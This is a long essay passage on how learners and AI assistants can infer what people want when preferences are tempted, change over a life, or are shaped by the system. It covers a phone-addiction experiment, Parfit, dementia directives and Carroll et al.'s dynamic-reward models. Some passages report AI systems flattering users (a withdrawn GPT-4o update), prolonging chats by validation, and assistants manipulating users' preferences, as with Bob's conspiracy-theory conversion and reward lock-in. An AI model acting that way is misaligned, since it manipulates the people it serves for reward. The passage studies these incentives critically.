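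In a separate random draw, 60 per cent of participants received a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. Participants were not paid to use the tool, but 89 per cent set a limit that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78 per cent still had one in the final three weeks. Over twelve weeks the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep it for three weeks.

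Confusion and the wish to please researchers made the evidence from Carrera's gym contracts harder to interpret. Allcott and colleagues think these problems matter less here, because participants kept their limits for weeks, and those with tighter limits also reported more signs of addiction and a stronger wish to cut down. Participants were also slightly naive about their future use. Those with neither the payments nor the tool underestimated it by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use.

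To estimate how much use people would not have chosen in advance, the researchers fitted a model in which $x$ minutes of use are worth $u(x)$ to a person beforehand. When the time comes, she chooses as if they were worth

$$u(x)+\gamma x,$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of the temptation. A learner that took her choices at face value would credit every minute with $\gamma$ more than she would herself. Because use is habit-forming, temptation has a larger effect in the long run. The model assumes that the limits removed temptation entirely, which gives an immediate effect of 22 minutes a day. With habit included, the effect grows to 48 minutes, or 31 per cent of all use.

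The 31 per cent estimate depends on the model's assumptions about demand and habit as well as on the experiment. The participants were not typical Americans, though weighting them to resemble the population increases the estimate. The surveys also guided people through setting limits, and the tool alone would probably have had less effect. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song point out in a later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026), that short videos have become far more popular since 2020.

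Self-control problems also affected participants very differently, adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of them and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. A platform that discounted everybody's viewing time by the average of 31 per cent would misjudge most of its users. It would also need to know which minutes to discount, because cutting all of Nina's viewing times by the same proportion would still leave the prank ahead of the lesson.

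### A fast system and a slow one

A person who opens an app for a good reason may stay on it by impulse. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models such a person as two decision-makers. System 2 is slow, looks ahead and decides whether to open the app, while system 1 is fast and reacts to whatever is on the screen. If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. System 2 gets to make that decision only when an item doesn't appeal to system 1.

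Each item is worth $v$ to system 2 until it has had enough, and nothing afterwards. After each item there is a probability $q$ that it wants to continue. Every item also takes time that would otherwise be worth $W$. The probability that an item appeals to system 1 is $p$, which the paper calls moreishness, after foods like potato chips that are hard to stop eating. The average session has

$$\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

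items, of which the first term counts those the user wanted and the second those she watched after she had had enough. If she opens the app, an average session is worth

$$\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

to her. Suppose $v=2$ and $W=1$, so that each wanted item leaves her better off by 1 and each unwanted one leaves her worse off by 1. The platform can change its content in several ways:

| Content | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Value to the user |
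|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ($q=0.8$, $p=0$) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer ($q=0.875$, $p=0$) | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish ($q=0.8$, $p=0.75$) | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Still more moreish ($q=0.8$, $p=0.83$) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Two of these changes lengthen the average session from five items to eight, but one leaves the user better off and the other leaves her worse off. A platform that measured only session length could not tell them apart, even if its owners wanted to make her happy. If they kept making the content more moreish, her sessions would lengthen until they were worth nothing to her. Beyond that point she would delete the app, just after her longest sessions.

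Her decision to open the app is better evidence of what she wants than how long she stays. Arpit Agarwal and colleagues used this idea in 2024 to design a recommender that estimates the value of content from whether people come back later. They assumed that temptation wears off faster than real benefit. But opening an app can be impulsive too. In the Digital Addiction sample, more than 70 per cent of people said they often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up.

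Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, builds a version of inverse reinforcement learning for people with two systems. In his example, a dieter chooses between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. System 1 values the doughnut at 1 and the kale at 0, while system 2 values them at −1 and 1. System 2 can overrule system 1, but this takes effort equal to $\psi$ times the value system 1 gives up. After subtracting that effort, kale is worth $1-\psi$ and the doughnut −1, so the dieter eats kale only if $\psi$ is at most 2.

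If she orders today for tomorrow, both systems discount the result, but system 1 discounts it more. With discount factors of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, she orders kale as long as $\psi$ is at most $2\times0.99/0.6=3.3$. A dieter with $\psi=3$ will eat a doughnut now and order kale for tomorrow.

Peysakhovich then simulated such a dieter on a grid with a doughnut in one square and kale in another. She detours around the doughnut to reach the kale if she starts far enough away, but eats the doughnut if she starts next to it. Standard IRL, even when given the true discount rates, inferred from many such paths that she likes doughnuts, because it had no other way to explain why she ate one when it was close. An assistant relying on this result would bring her a doughnut when she would rather have nothing. IRL with the correct two-system model attributed the liking for doughnuts to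 system 1 alone.

The two-system learner did less well when it assumed the wrong interaction between the systems. In one version of the model, system 1 foresees that system 2 will overrule it later, and in another it does not. A learner that wrongly assumed system 1 lacks this foresight made the same mistake as standard IRL, while one that wrongly assumed system 1 has it still ranked the options correctly. A platform also has less informative data than this learner. It observes Nina mainly when she already has the app open, which is like being next to the doughnut, and it may never find out that she leaves her phone in another room to avoid the app.

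### Training the feed

Nina could try to train the feed by refusing what tempts her. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses what this would take. In the model, system 2 decides whether to start on an item, and system 1 decides how long to continue. The platform shows whichever item it predicts she will stay on longest.

Suppose pranks (item $a$) keep Nina on the app for 10 minutes once she starts, and Spanish lessons (item $b$) for 4. Shirali writes these times as $1/\alpha(a)$ and $1/\alpha(b)$, so $\alpha(a)=0.1$ and $\alpha(b)=0.25$. If Nina always starts the lessons but starts the pranks only with probability $f(a)$, the platform gains more by showing lessons when

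$$\frac{f(a)}{\alpha(a)}<\frac{1}{\alpha(b)},\qquad\text{or}\qquad f(a)<\frac{\alpha(a)}{\alpha(b)}=0.4.$$

If she accepts half the pranks, each prank the platform shows still brings it 5 minutes of viewing on average, compared with 4 for a lesson, so it keeps showing pranks. If she accepts three in ten, a prank brings only 3 minutes and the platform switches to lessons. Moderate restraint would therefore reduce her viewing without changing what the platform shows her.

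Refusing also has a cost, because she gets some enjoyment from the pranks. Say a prank is worth 8 to her and a lesson 10. In the hardest case, so many other users love pranks that the platform shows them to everyone at first, and Nina has to turn them down outright to show that she is different. If she accepts them, she gets 8 every time. If she refuses, she gets nothing now and 10 every time afterwards. With a discount factor of $\gamma$ per recommendation, refusing is better if

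$$\frac{10\gamma}{1-\gamma}>\frac{8}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \gamma>0.8.$$

Shirali expresses this as a horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which here must be longer than 5 recommendations for Nina to train the feed, or longer than 10 if the pranks were worth 9 to her. If her horizon is too short, she accepts every prank, and her record looks the same as that of someone who likes pranks best. People with short horizons are therefore the least likely to train the feed, even though they most need to.

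A "not interested" button would help, even if pressing it were a slight nuisance. If each press lowers Nina's utility by 0.2, the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5, because she can signal her preferences and still watch nearly four in ten of the pranks. The model assumes that she knows exactly what each item is worth to her and that the platform fully understands how its users respond. Real platforms have such buttons, but *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) notes that people rarely use them and that those who use them find it hard to see any effect.

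### Asking people what they want to see

Another approach is to ask people what they want and rank posts by their answers. In an audit of Twitter that Lerman cites, Smitha Milli and colleagues found that ranking by engagement amplified divisive posts and left users less satisfied. When they ranked posts by what users said they wanted to see, the posts contained less anger and hostility, but users may also have seen fewer opposing views.

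How people are asked what they want affects whether they prefer the resulting feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants compared their usual kind of feed with one based on an interview about what they wanted. They preferred the interview-based feed 48 per cent of the time, but still preferred the usual kind 29 per cent of the time, and had no preference in the rest. When participants instead specified their wishes through a structured manual procedure, the split was almost even, with 33 per cent for the resulting feed and 28 per cent for the usual kind.

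*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with poor sources. Participants put together a news feed for an imaginary person. Their feeds used more reliable sources than a feed designed for engagement, and they considered their own feeds more satisfying. But people may choose worthier reading for someone else than they would enjoy themselves. The researchers also left out anyone whose behaviour matched their stated wishes, so the study cannot show how common the gap is.

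Barua and colleagues tested, in everyday use, a browser extension that adjusts YouTube Shorts to people's stated wishes. It asks short questions while people scroll, such as whether they want more videos like this one, and suggests preferences they might want to add. It then adds and removes videos, and simulates viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's own recommender. In effect, the software trains the recommender for the user, which Shirali's user would have to do herself.

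Fifteen people took part for ten days. Some had the full system, while the others had to state and update their preferences on their own initiative. People with the full system wanted 49.3 per cent of the videos, compared with 20.3 per cent for the others, and spent 58.7 per cent of their viewing time on wanted videos, compared with 21 per cent. They revised their preferences an average of 11.5 times, compared with 0.14 for the others. The sample is tiny, and the extension helped to shape the preferences by which the researchers judged it. Still, the people who had to revise their preferences on their own initiative hardly ever did, so an unused settings page is poor evidence that users are content.

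### Chatbots

Chatbots can also gain from conversations that their users would rather have kept short. Shirali gives the example of a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings, even if this delays their progress. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues reported a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day. Those who used it more reported greater loneliness, emotional dependence on it and problematic use. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. They also had no way to limit their future use in the trial, so we can't tell from it how much they would have chosen in advance.

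Developers train chatbots largely on ratings. These are more deliberate than viewing time, but they can also reflect a passing reaction. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

### Addictive design in court

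Courts have begun to consider whether platforms are responsible for use that people regret. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. According to Allcott and colleagues, it was the first of thousands of social media addiction cases to reach trial, and the law was still unsettled in June. Legislators have also restricted particular features. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, for example, prohibits platforms from showing algorithmic feeds to under-18s without a parent's consent.

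Courts and legislators need a way to distinguish addictive features from ones that people simply enjoy. Allcott and colleagues propose that a feature is addictive if users choosing in advance would rather not have it, even though they use it in the moment. Session length isn't a good test, because both kinds of feature increase it. A platform could instead let people switch off autoplay from tomorrow and count how many do, although a refusal would be as ambiguous as it was with the savings accounts and the smokers' deposits.

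### Heavy use that people enjoy

In the Digital Addiction survey, 42 per cent of people said they used their phones the right amount, and only 19 per cent thought their phone use made their lives worse. Even people who use an app too much can gain a great deal from it. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across all American social media users, while estimates of what users gain from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. Those estimates may be partly misleading, because some people stay on a platform only for fear of missing out while everyone else is there. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that some users would prefer the platform not to exist.

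What people say they want can also be wrong. Participants in the experiment set limits that would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day, but the tool reduced it by only 22, mainly because they postponed the limits when they reached them. Some postponements were probably lapses. Others may have been sensible because the limit itself was a mistake, for instance if it interrupted a conversation. A short wait might help distinguish the two. Some participants had to wait up to 20 minutes before continuing, and if temptation fades in that time, a person who still wants to continue is more likely to have a good reason.

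People may also say they want serious news because it sounds respectable. Brown accepts that people form some preferences only when asked about them, and describes a case in which behaviour was more informative than self-description. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. A recommender that relied only on what she said about herself might never have suggested them. But Brown warns against reading too much into a feed, since a user can't tell whether it reflects her behaviour or the neighbourhood she lives in.

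## A person who comes to want something else for good: values that change over a life

Most of the people in the earlier cases disown part of what they do, but someone's values can also change permanently, without wavering or regret. A young radical may become a contented landlord who thinks his old opinions were naive, although at twenty he would have called the change a betrayal. It isn't obvious that he is mistaken at either age, so a learner that sorts behaviour into preferences and errors has no clear basis for classing what he does at either age as an error.

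### The Russian nobleman

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of her husband as a later self, no longer the man who asked for the promise. In middle age, he asks her to consent to revoking the document.

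The document is a commitment device, and a learner that treated every such device as a sign of what a person really wants would infer that the young man's values are the real ones. But the older man may hold his view calmly for decades, so the young man is not guarding against a moment of temptation. Parfit contrasts him with someone who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. Begging doesn't release the friend, because addiction clouds judgement. Most people think that a person whose judgement is clear can release others from promises they made to him. The older man is of sound mind and says he releases his wife, so she can consider herself bound only if, in some sense, he is not the person she made the promise to.

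Parfit's account of personal identity provides such a sense. He calls two stages of a life connected if direct psychological links join them, such as a memory, an intention later carried out, or a lasting character trait. The stages are continuous if a chain of such links joins them. A woman who has forgotten a day twenty years ago is not connected to it by memory, but she is continuous with it if on every day since then she remembered the day before. Connectedness is a matter of degree and can weaken. If identity consists only of these relations, we can describe a life as a series of selves, much as historians divide England's past into Anglo-Saxon and medieval periods. The wife may then feel that the young man she married no longer exists, and that nobody can release her from her promise to him, as if she had promised a dying man to help his children.

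Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that Parfit also thinks a person can bind only his present self. If the older man is a different self, the young man has tried to give away someone else's inheritance. The wife has aged too, so by the same reasoning her promise may no longer bind her. The husband has lost his socialism but kept some of his memories and character traits, so he should keep some right to release her. When Parfit retold the story in 1984, the young man spoke of his "corrupted later self", which assumes the change is for the worse.

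Korsgaard replies to Parfit in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* that a person's reasons for regarding herself as one agent over time are practical and don't depend on any deep fact about identity. A person has only one body to act with, for example, and many of her projects take years. On this view, the young man and the older man have to share a life. That gives each a reason to take the other's values into account, but it doesn't establish whose should prevail.

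Suppose the nobleman gives half his allowance to the peasants' cause every year for ten years, and then gives nothing for the next ten. A learner that assumes fixed preferences plus noise will infer from ten gifts in twenty years that he is indifferent between giving and keeping the money, which he has never been. If the learner uses only the last ten years, it will correctly infer what he wants now, but an assistant that acts on that result sides with the older man without having considered the young man's claim.

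### How much people change, and how much they expect to

People's values often change over their lives, though few people prepare for this as the nobleman does. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers, while older people give more priority to emotional stability and close relationships. Studies that follow people through adulthood find that their personalities shift towards greater self-control. Choosing can also change a preference, as people often value an option more after they have chosen it, mostly when their initial preference was weak.

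In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported that people underestimate how much they will change. In studies of more than 19,000 adults, they asked some people how much their personality, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others how much they expected to change over the next ten. At every age, people expected less change than people ten years older reported. The researchers called this the end-of-history illusion. In one experiment, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier.

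The forecasts and the memories came from different people, and people may remember more change than really happened. For personality, the researchers could check this against a survey that had measured the same people about ten years apart, and they concluded that poor forecasts were at least partly responsible for the difference. They had no such check for values. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a statistical objection. Suppose someone rates the importance of tradition at 4 out of 7 and knows that in ten years she will rate it at either 3 or 5, with equal probability. Her best single forecast is 4, so she seems to expect no change although she is certain of one. This doesn't explain the concert prices, because someone who knows her tastes will change in an unknown direction should offer less for the distant ticket. But a band may also get worse in ten years, which would lower the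 price people put on an old favourite.

If the illusion is real, few people will take precautions like the nobleman's, so the fact that someone took none would be weak evidence that she would welcome the values she later acquires.

### Experiences that change the chooser

Even a person who expects to change may be unable to judge the change in advance. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and change what they care about most. One of her examples is having a first child. Before the birth, a woman can't know what being a parent will be like for her, so she can't put a value on it. Having the child may also change the preferences she would use to decide.

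Suppose she loves travel and quiet evenings, and rates her life at 8 without a child and 5 with one. If she became a mother, she would rate life without a child at 4 and life with one at 9. A learner trained only on her earlier choices would advise her against having a child, while one trained only on her later choices would approve. Regret helped to identify errors in the earlier cases, but it can't here, because she will be glad of her decision either way.

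Critics of Paul reply that the woman can rely on what other parents report, as patients do when they choose a treatment. Those reports may well tell her whether she would be glad afterwards. But contented parents judge by the values that parenthood gave them, and she still has to decide how much those values should count now. Paul suggests that she choose partly by whether she wants to find out what her new life and preferences would be like. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites Paul as a reason not to anchor people to their current values, since this could keep them from experiences that often change values.

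### Averaging over past, present and future selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whom Tomašev and colleagues also cite, proposes a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). A person should choose the option with the highest weighted average of the values that her past, present and future selves give it:

$$V(o)=\sum_i w_i\,U_i(o), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1,$$

where $U_i(o)$ is the value of option $o$ to self $i$ and $w_i$ is that self's weight. Suppose the nobleman applies this in middle age, and expects that in old age he will regain some sympathy for the peasants:

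| Self | Weight | Giving the land away | Keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young (past) | 0.3 | 10 | 0 |
| Middle-aged (present) | 0.4 | 1 | 7 |
| Old (future) | 0.3 | 4 | 5 |
| Weighted average | | 4.6 | 4.3 |

He should give the land away, although two of the three selves would rather keep it, because the young man cares so much more.

The main objection is that the answer depends on the weights, and it is unclear what should determine them. If the young man's weight falls to 0.2 and the middle-aged man's rises to 0.5, keeping the land scores higher, by 5.0 to 3.7. Pettigrew considers several grounds for giving a self more weight, such as how much it has in common with the present one, but he doesn't think rationality requires a single set of weights. If each self may choose the weights, the nobleman and his younger self will probably choose differently, which turns their disagreement about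 the land into one about weights.

The average also requires a common scale. If the middle-aged man's values were 2 and 14 instead of 1 and 7, he would make the same choice, but the original weights would favour keeping the land by 7.1 to 5.0. A learner could not infer the right scale from his choices because, as with the canteen customer, a self that cares twice as much looks the same as one that chooses twice as reliably.

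### A directive written before dementia

Hospitals sometimes have to choose between what a patient wanted earlier and what she wants now. An advance directive is a set of instructions a person writes for a time when she can no longer make medical decisions. Suppose a woman who prizes her intellect writes one refusing any treatment that would prolong her life with dementia. Years later she has dementia, enjoys music and gardening, and needs antibiotics to survive.

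Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, argues that her directive should prevail. He thinks we should respect people's decisions, even those that seem bad for them, because autonomy lets people shape their lives by their own values. If the reason were instead that people usually know their own interests best, an old directive would have little force, because people are poor judges of circumstances they have never been in. The woman's directive is a judgement about the kind of life she wants to have led, so respecting her autonomy requires doctors to follow it, provided that she didn't change her mind while she was still competent.

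Dworkin tests this view on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions and then, close to death, pleads for one. If the man is of sound mind, Dworkin would give him the blood, even if everyone is sure that he will be appalled tomorrow. If an accident has deranged him, and he would be equally appalled on recovering, giving him the blood would violate his autonomy. The cases differ because the man is capable of changing his earlier decision only if he is of sound mind. He would regret the transfusion in either case.

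Dworkin accepts that, on his view, autonomy would require doctors to let a patient with dementia die while she begs for treatment, if she had refused it in advance. He allows that they may have other good reasons to treat her, but says that doing so would violate her autonomy. He also requires that she actually made a past decision about the situation she is now in, not just that refusing treatment would fit her former habits. A learner that inferred from decades of behaviour what she would have wanted could therefore provide evidence about her interests, but its conclusion would not have the authority of an advance directive.

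In his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin applied this view to Margo, a woman with dementia whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin supposes she had signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that he distinguishes experiential interests, which are in having enjoyable experiences, from critical interests, which are in the success of what a person values. A critical interest can outlast a person's awareness of it. For example, if a sailor cared about his wooden boat, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake after he dies. Dworkin thinks Margo's critical interest in avoiding a life with dementia likewise survives her forgetting it, and outweighs her present enjoyment.

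The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argued in 1986 that a decision made now can affect only the patient's present and future, so there is no point in serving interests she no longer has. She also questioned whether a patient whose psychology has changed so drastically is still the same person. Dworkin believes that she is, but concedes that many of his conclusions would fail if she were not. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser concludes that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. Dresser (2018) adds that society's duty to protect people with disabilities is a further reason to limit what directives can require.

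The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska accepts much of Dworkin's framework, but in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) she argues, against him, that some patients with dementia can still form critical interests and still have the capacity for autonomy. She separates the ability to value something from the ability to act on that value in a complicated world. A patient with moderate Alzheimer's disease may be too confused to arrange a visit from her daughter but still care deeply about her family. On Jaworska's view, the patient's present values then take priority over the directive, and her carers should help her act on them.

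Dresser's argument protects a patient with dementia who enjoys life but no longer values anything beyond the moment, while Jaworska's argument about values does not. Jaworska has since argued that such a patient's interest in survival can still outweigh the earlier self's interest in a fitting end to her life story, because a period of dementia can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life.

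### The Dutch Supreme Court's ruling

In 2020 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands ruled on a directive that asked for euthanasia. Buijsen (2022), in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, describes the patient as a 74-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. Her mother had spent years in a nursing home with dementia, and she was determined to avoid the same fate. Shortly after her diagnosis, she made a written request for euthanasia, to be carried out once she could no longer live at home but was "still somewhat competent". About a year before her death, she changed the timing to "when I consider the time right" and added that it should be at her request.

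She never asked her family doctor to carry out her directive. At home she often said that she wanted to die, but not now. After she moved to a nursing home, the doctor there asked her several times whether she wanted to die, and she answered that it wasn't that bad yet. One physician found her cheerful, but she was often in distress. At her husband's request, the nursing-home doctor decided to act on the directive and, with the family's knowledge, secretly put a sedative in the woman's coffee. The woman drew back when the doctor inserted the drip, and later woke and tried to sit up. Her family held her down while the doctor gave the rest of the lethal drug.

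A euthanasia review committee found that the doctor had not met the legal requirements, partly because the two versions of the directive conflicted. A disciplinary board reprimanded her, and an appeal board reduced the reprimand to a warning. A district court cleared her in the first criminal prosecution under the 2002 euthanasia law. The court reasoned that if the woman had wanted euthanasia only when she could still choose the moment herself, her directive would have had no purpose.

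The Supreme Court upheld that judgment and quashed the warning. According to the Dutch Supreme Court (2020), a written request can replace a spoken one if it specifically asks for euthanasia in a state of advanced dementia. Doctors may interpret unclear wording using other evidence of what the patient intended. The patient must also be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. There is reason to consult two independent doctors instead of one. A doctor may give a sedative beforehand if the patient is likely to behave unpredictably.

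Once a patient can no longer form a will about euthanasia, the court does not automatically treat what she says as withdrawing her request. But her words and behaviour can still show that her condition isn't the one she described in it. Asscher and van de Vathorst (2020), in *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor*, conclude that a patient who seems content, or acts as if she wants to live, cannot receive euthanasia. The ruling therefore falls between Dworkin's position and Dresser's, because the earlier self defines what would be unbearable and the later self's condition determines whether it has occurred. A patient as happy as Margo would not qualify for euthanasia, although Margo's imagined directive only refused treatment, which the ruling did not cover.

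The woman's "not now" may have been a sincere judgement that life was still worth living, or it may have been procrastination, repeated each time the decision came near. She also changed her directive while still competent, which makes it less clear what even her earlier self wanted. Buijsen criticises the court for never mentioning fundamental rights, such as the right to life and the state's duty to protect people who can't decide freely. After the ruling, the review committees relaxed their guidance for doctors, according to DutchNews.nl's *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients* (2020). Between 2012 and 2019, only 14 of the 947 reported cases of euthanasia involving dementia had relied on a written directive.

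### Directives for an illness that passes

Unlike patients with advanced dementia, people with bipolar disorder usually recover from an episode and can then say whether their doctors did the right thing. Some of them write self-binding directives, which instruct clinicians to treat them during a future severe episode even if they refuse at the time.

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a British survey of 932 people diagnosed with bipolar disorder. Seventy-seven per cent thought such directives a good idea, 13 per cent were undecided and 10 per cent were against. Of the 565 who gave usable reasons, 82 per cent were in favour, and nearly nine in ten of these said that illness distorts their thinking. One recalled having very different views when last detained, and wanted doctors to act on the views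 held when well. A third of the 565 had been detained for treatment at least once, including 36 per cent of supporters and 25 per cent of opponents, so many supporters knew what they were endorsing.

The survey went to over 20,000 people on a charity's mailing list, and only 5.6 per cent completed it, so the true level of support may be quite different. The respondents were also presumably well when they answered, so their answers reflect the views of the self that writes the directive. Of the opponents who gave reasons, 40 per cent said that their thinking during an episode could be valid. But unlike the young nobleman, someone who has been through several episodes knows both states from experience and can revise the directive after each one.

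Dutch law has recognised self-binding directives since 2008, but very few people have one. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven Dutch patients who had one, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. Many valued the chance to start treatment before a patient became dangerous, but they found it hard to decide when a directive should take effect. If clinicians act too early, they may overrule someone who is still competent to change her mind, which Dworkin's argument would not allow.

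### Learning, drift and damage

How much authority a later self deserves seems to depend on what caused the change. Suppose the nobleman discovers that peasants who receive land in his district soon lose it to moneylenders. His younger self would have accepted this as a reason to reconsider, so the change looks like learning, and his wife has good grounds to release him. If he changes his mind because a stroke has left him unable to follow an argument, the change looks like damage, and there is a stronger case for following the document. If he has just grown used to comfort and to the company of other landowners, his values have drifted. He may defend his new view well, but he didn't reach it through those arguments.

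Some changes don't fit neatly into one of these classes. A new parent learns what it is like to have a child, but her love for the child is not a fact she could have weighed beforehand. Dementia is damage, yet Jaworska's patient still has values of her own. Most supporters of self-binding directives see a manic episode as temporary damage, while some opponents think they may be right about things during one.

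The nobleman might refuse to give up the land in all three versions of the story, so a learner could not tell from his refusal alone which had happened. The learner could ask him to explain his old ideals and say what is wrong with them. If he has learned something, he can point to it. If he has brain damage, he may be unable to follow the question. If he has drifted, he may give a fluent answer that he made up afterwards, so it would help to know what happened to him in the intervening years. If a neighbour who hoped to buy the estate had spent those years trying to change the nobleman's opinions, the nobleman's wife would have a better reason to refuse him than if he had changed on his own.

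## An assistant serving a person whose preferences change

The neighbour who wanted the nobleman's estate would have needed years to change the nobleman's opinions. An assistant that someone talks to every day may have a better chance of changing that person's opinions. It may also change people without anyone intending it to, because some people are easier to satisfy once they have changed. The nobleman's wife only had to choose between her husband's earlier and later values, whereas such an assistant also influences what the later values are.

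### Fitting one reward function to a changing person

A learner that fitted one reward function to the nobleman's twenty years of choices would take him to be indifferent. Before reaching that point, such a learner also lags behind the person's change in preferences. Suppose a woman with health problems asks her assistant to help her eat better, and for 90 evenings she orders salad nine times in ten. Then she changes her mind and orders a burger nine times in ten. After 30 evenings of the new habit, the record contains 84 salads and 36 burgers, so the assistant still infers that she prefers salad. The totals become equal only after 90 evenings of the new habit, as long as the old one lasted.

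An assistant that gave recent meals more weight would catch up with a change in preferences sooner, even if it had caused the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar woman, who tells her assistant at the outset to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant learned during training that soothing her worries about her health leaves her more satisfied than urging her to eat well. It soothes her, and she stops worrying and ends up content with fast food. She sincerely wants the fast food she later orders, but partly because of the assistant's influence.

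### Preferences that the assistant can move

Reinforcement learning usually represents a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, $\theta$, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. In their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the rule for what happens next is

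$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t),$$

so an action can change the person as well as the world. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, which scores every event, including events that happen while the person is in some other state. A sober man can disapprove of what he will enjoy when drunk. If no course of action is best by all the reward functions a person could come to have, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

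A simpler approach would be to treat $\theta$ as part of the ordinary state and use one reward function that depends on it. They reply that such a function either scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment, which is only one of several options, or leaves open which preferences to use.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

One of their examples concerns a man called Bob, who is not the smoker from earlier. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary self. He scores the system's actions as follows:

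| | Showing conspiracy theories | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because ordinary Bob is judging it, and each later one scores 100. Over $n$ steps, influencing him is better than leaving him alone if

$$-100+100(n-1)>10n,$$

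which holds from three steps onwards. Over ten steps, the totals depend on whose preferences count:

| Preferences that count | Do nothing throughout | Show conspiracy theories throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob's at each moment | 100 | 800 |
| Bob's at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

If Bob's final preferences determine the score, the assistant has an incentive to convert him even when there is only one step, because his original preferences, which opposed the conversion, no longer count.

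Serving Bob's initial preferences protects him only if he starts out as his ordinary self. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system's best policy under this objective is to keep him one, and to turn him back if he recovers by chance, even though he then objects. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept him in the same state, he will probably give the same answer.

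Someone might accept the moment-by-moment total and conclude that converting Bob is best for him. Or they might say that ordinary Bob should have given a much lower score if he minded so much, but a lower score only increases the number of steps needed for the same result. If the first conspiracy theory scored −1,000, influencing Bob would still give the higher total from thirteen steps onwards. Ordinary Bob could make his objection grow with the number of steps, but the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop. The total also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs, and Pettigrew's weighted average had the same problem of needing a common scale.

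### Derek the poet

Another example comes from Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him, but once he is a poet, he will hate the life.

Carroll and colleagues score each step as an unhappy poet at −10. To complete the example, suppose Derek values a year as a poet at 10 while he still longs to be one, and both versions of him value any year not spent as a poet at 0. The assistant has ten years. If it encourages him from the first year on, he spends the other nine as a poet. If it ever stops, he gives up poetry and starts to long for it again.

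| Preferences that count | Leave him alone | Encourage him throughout | Encourage him, but stop in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|
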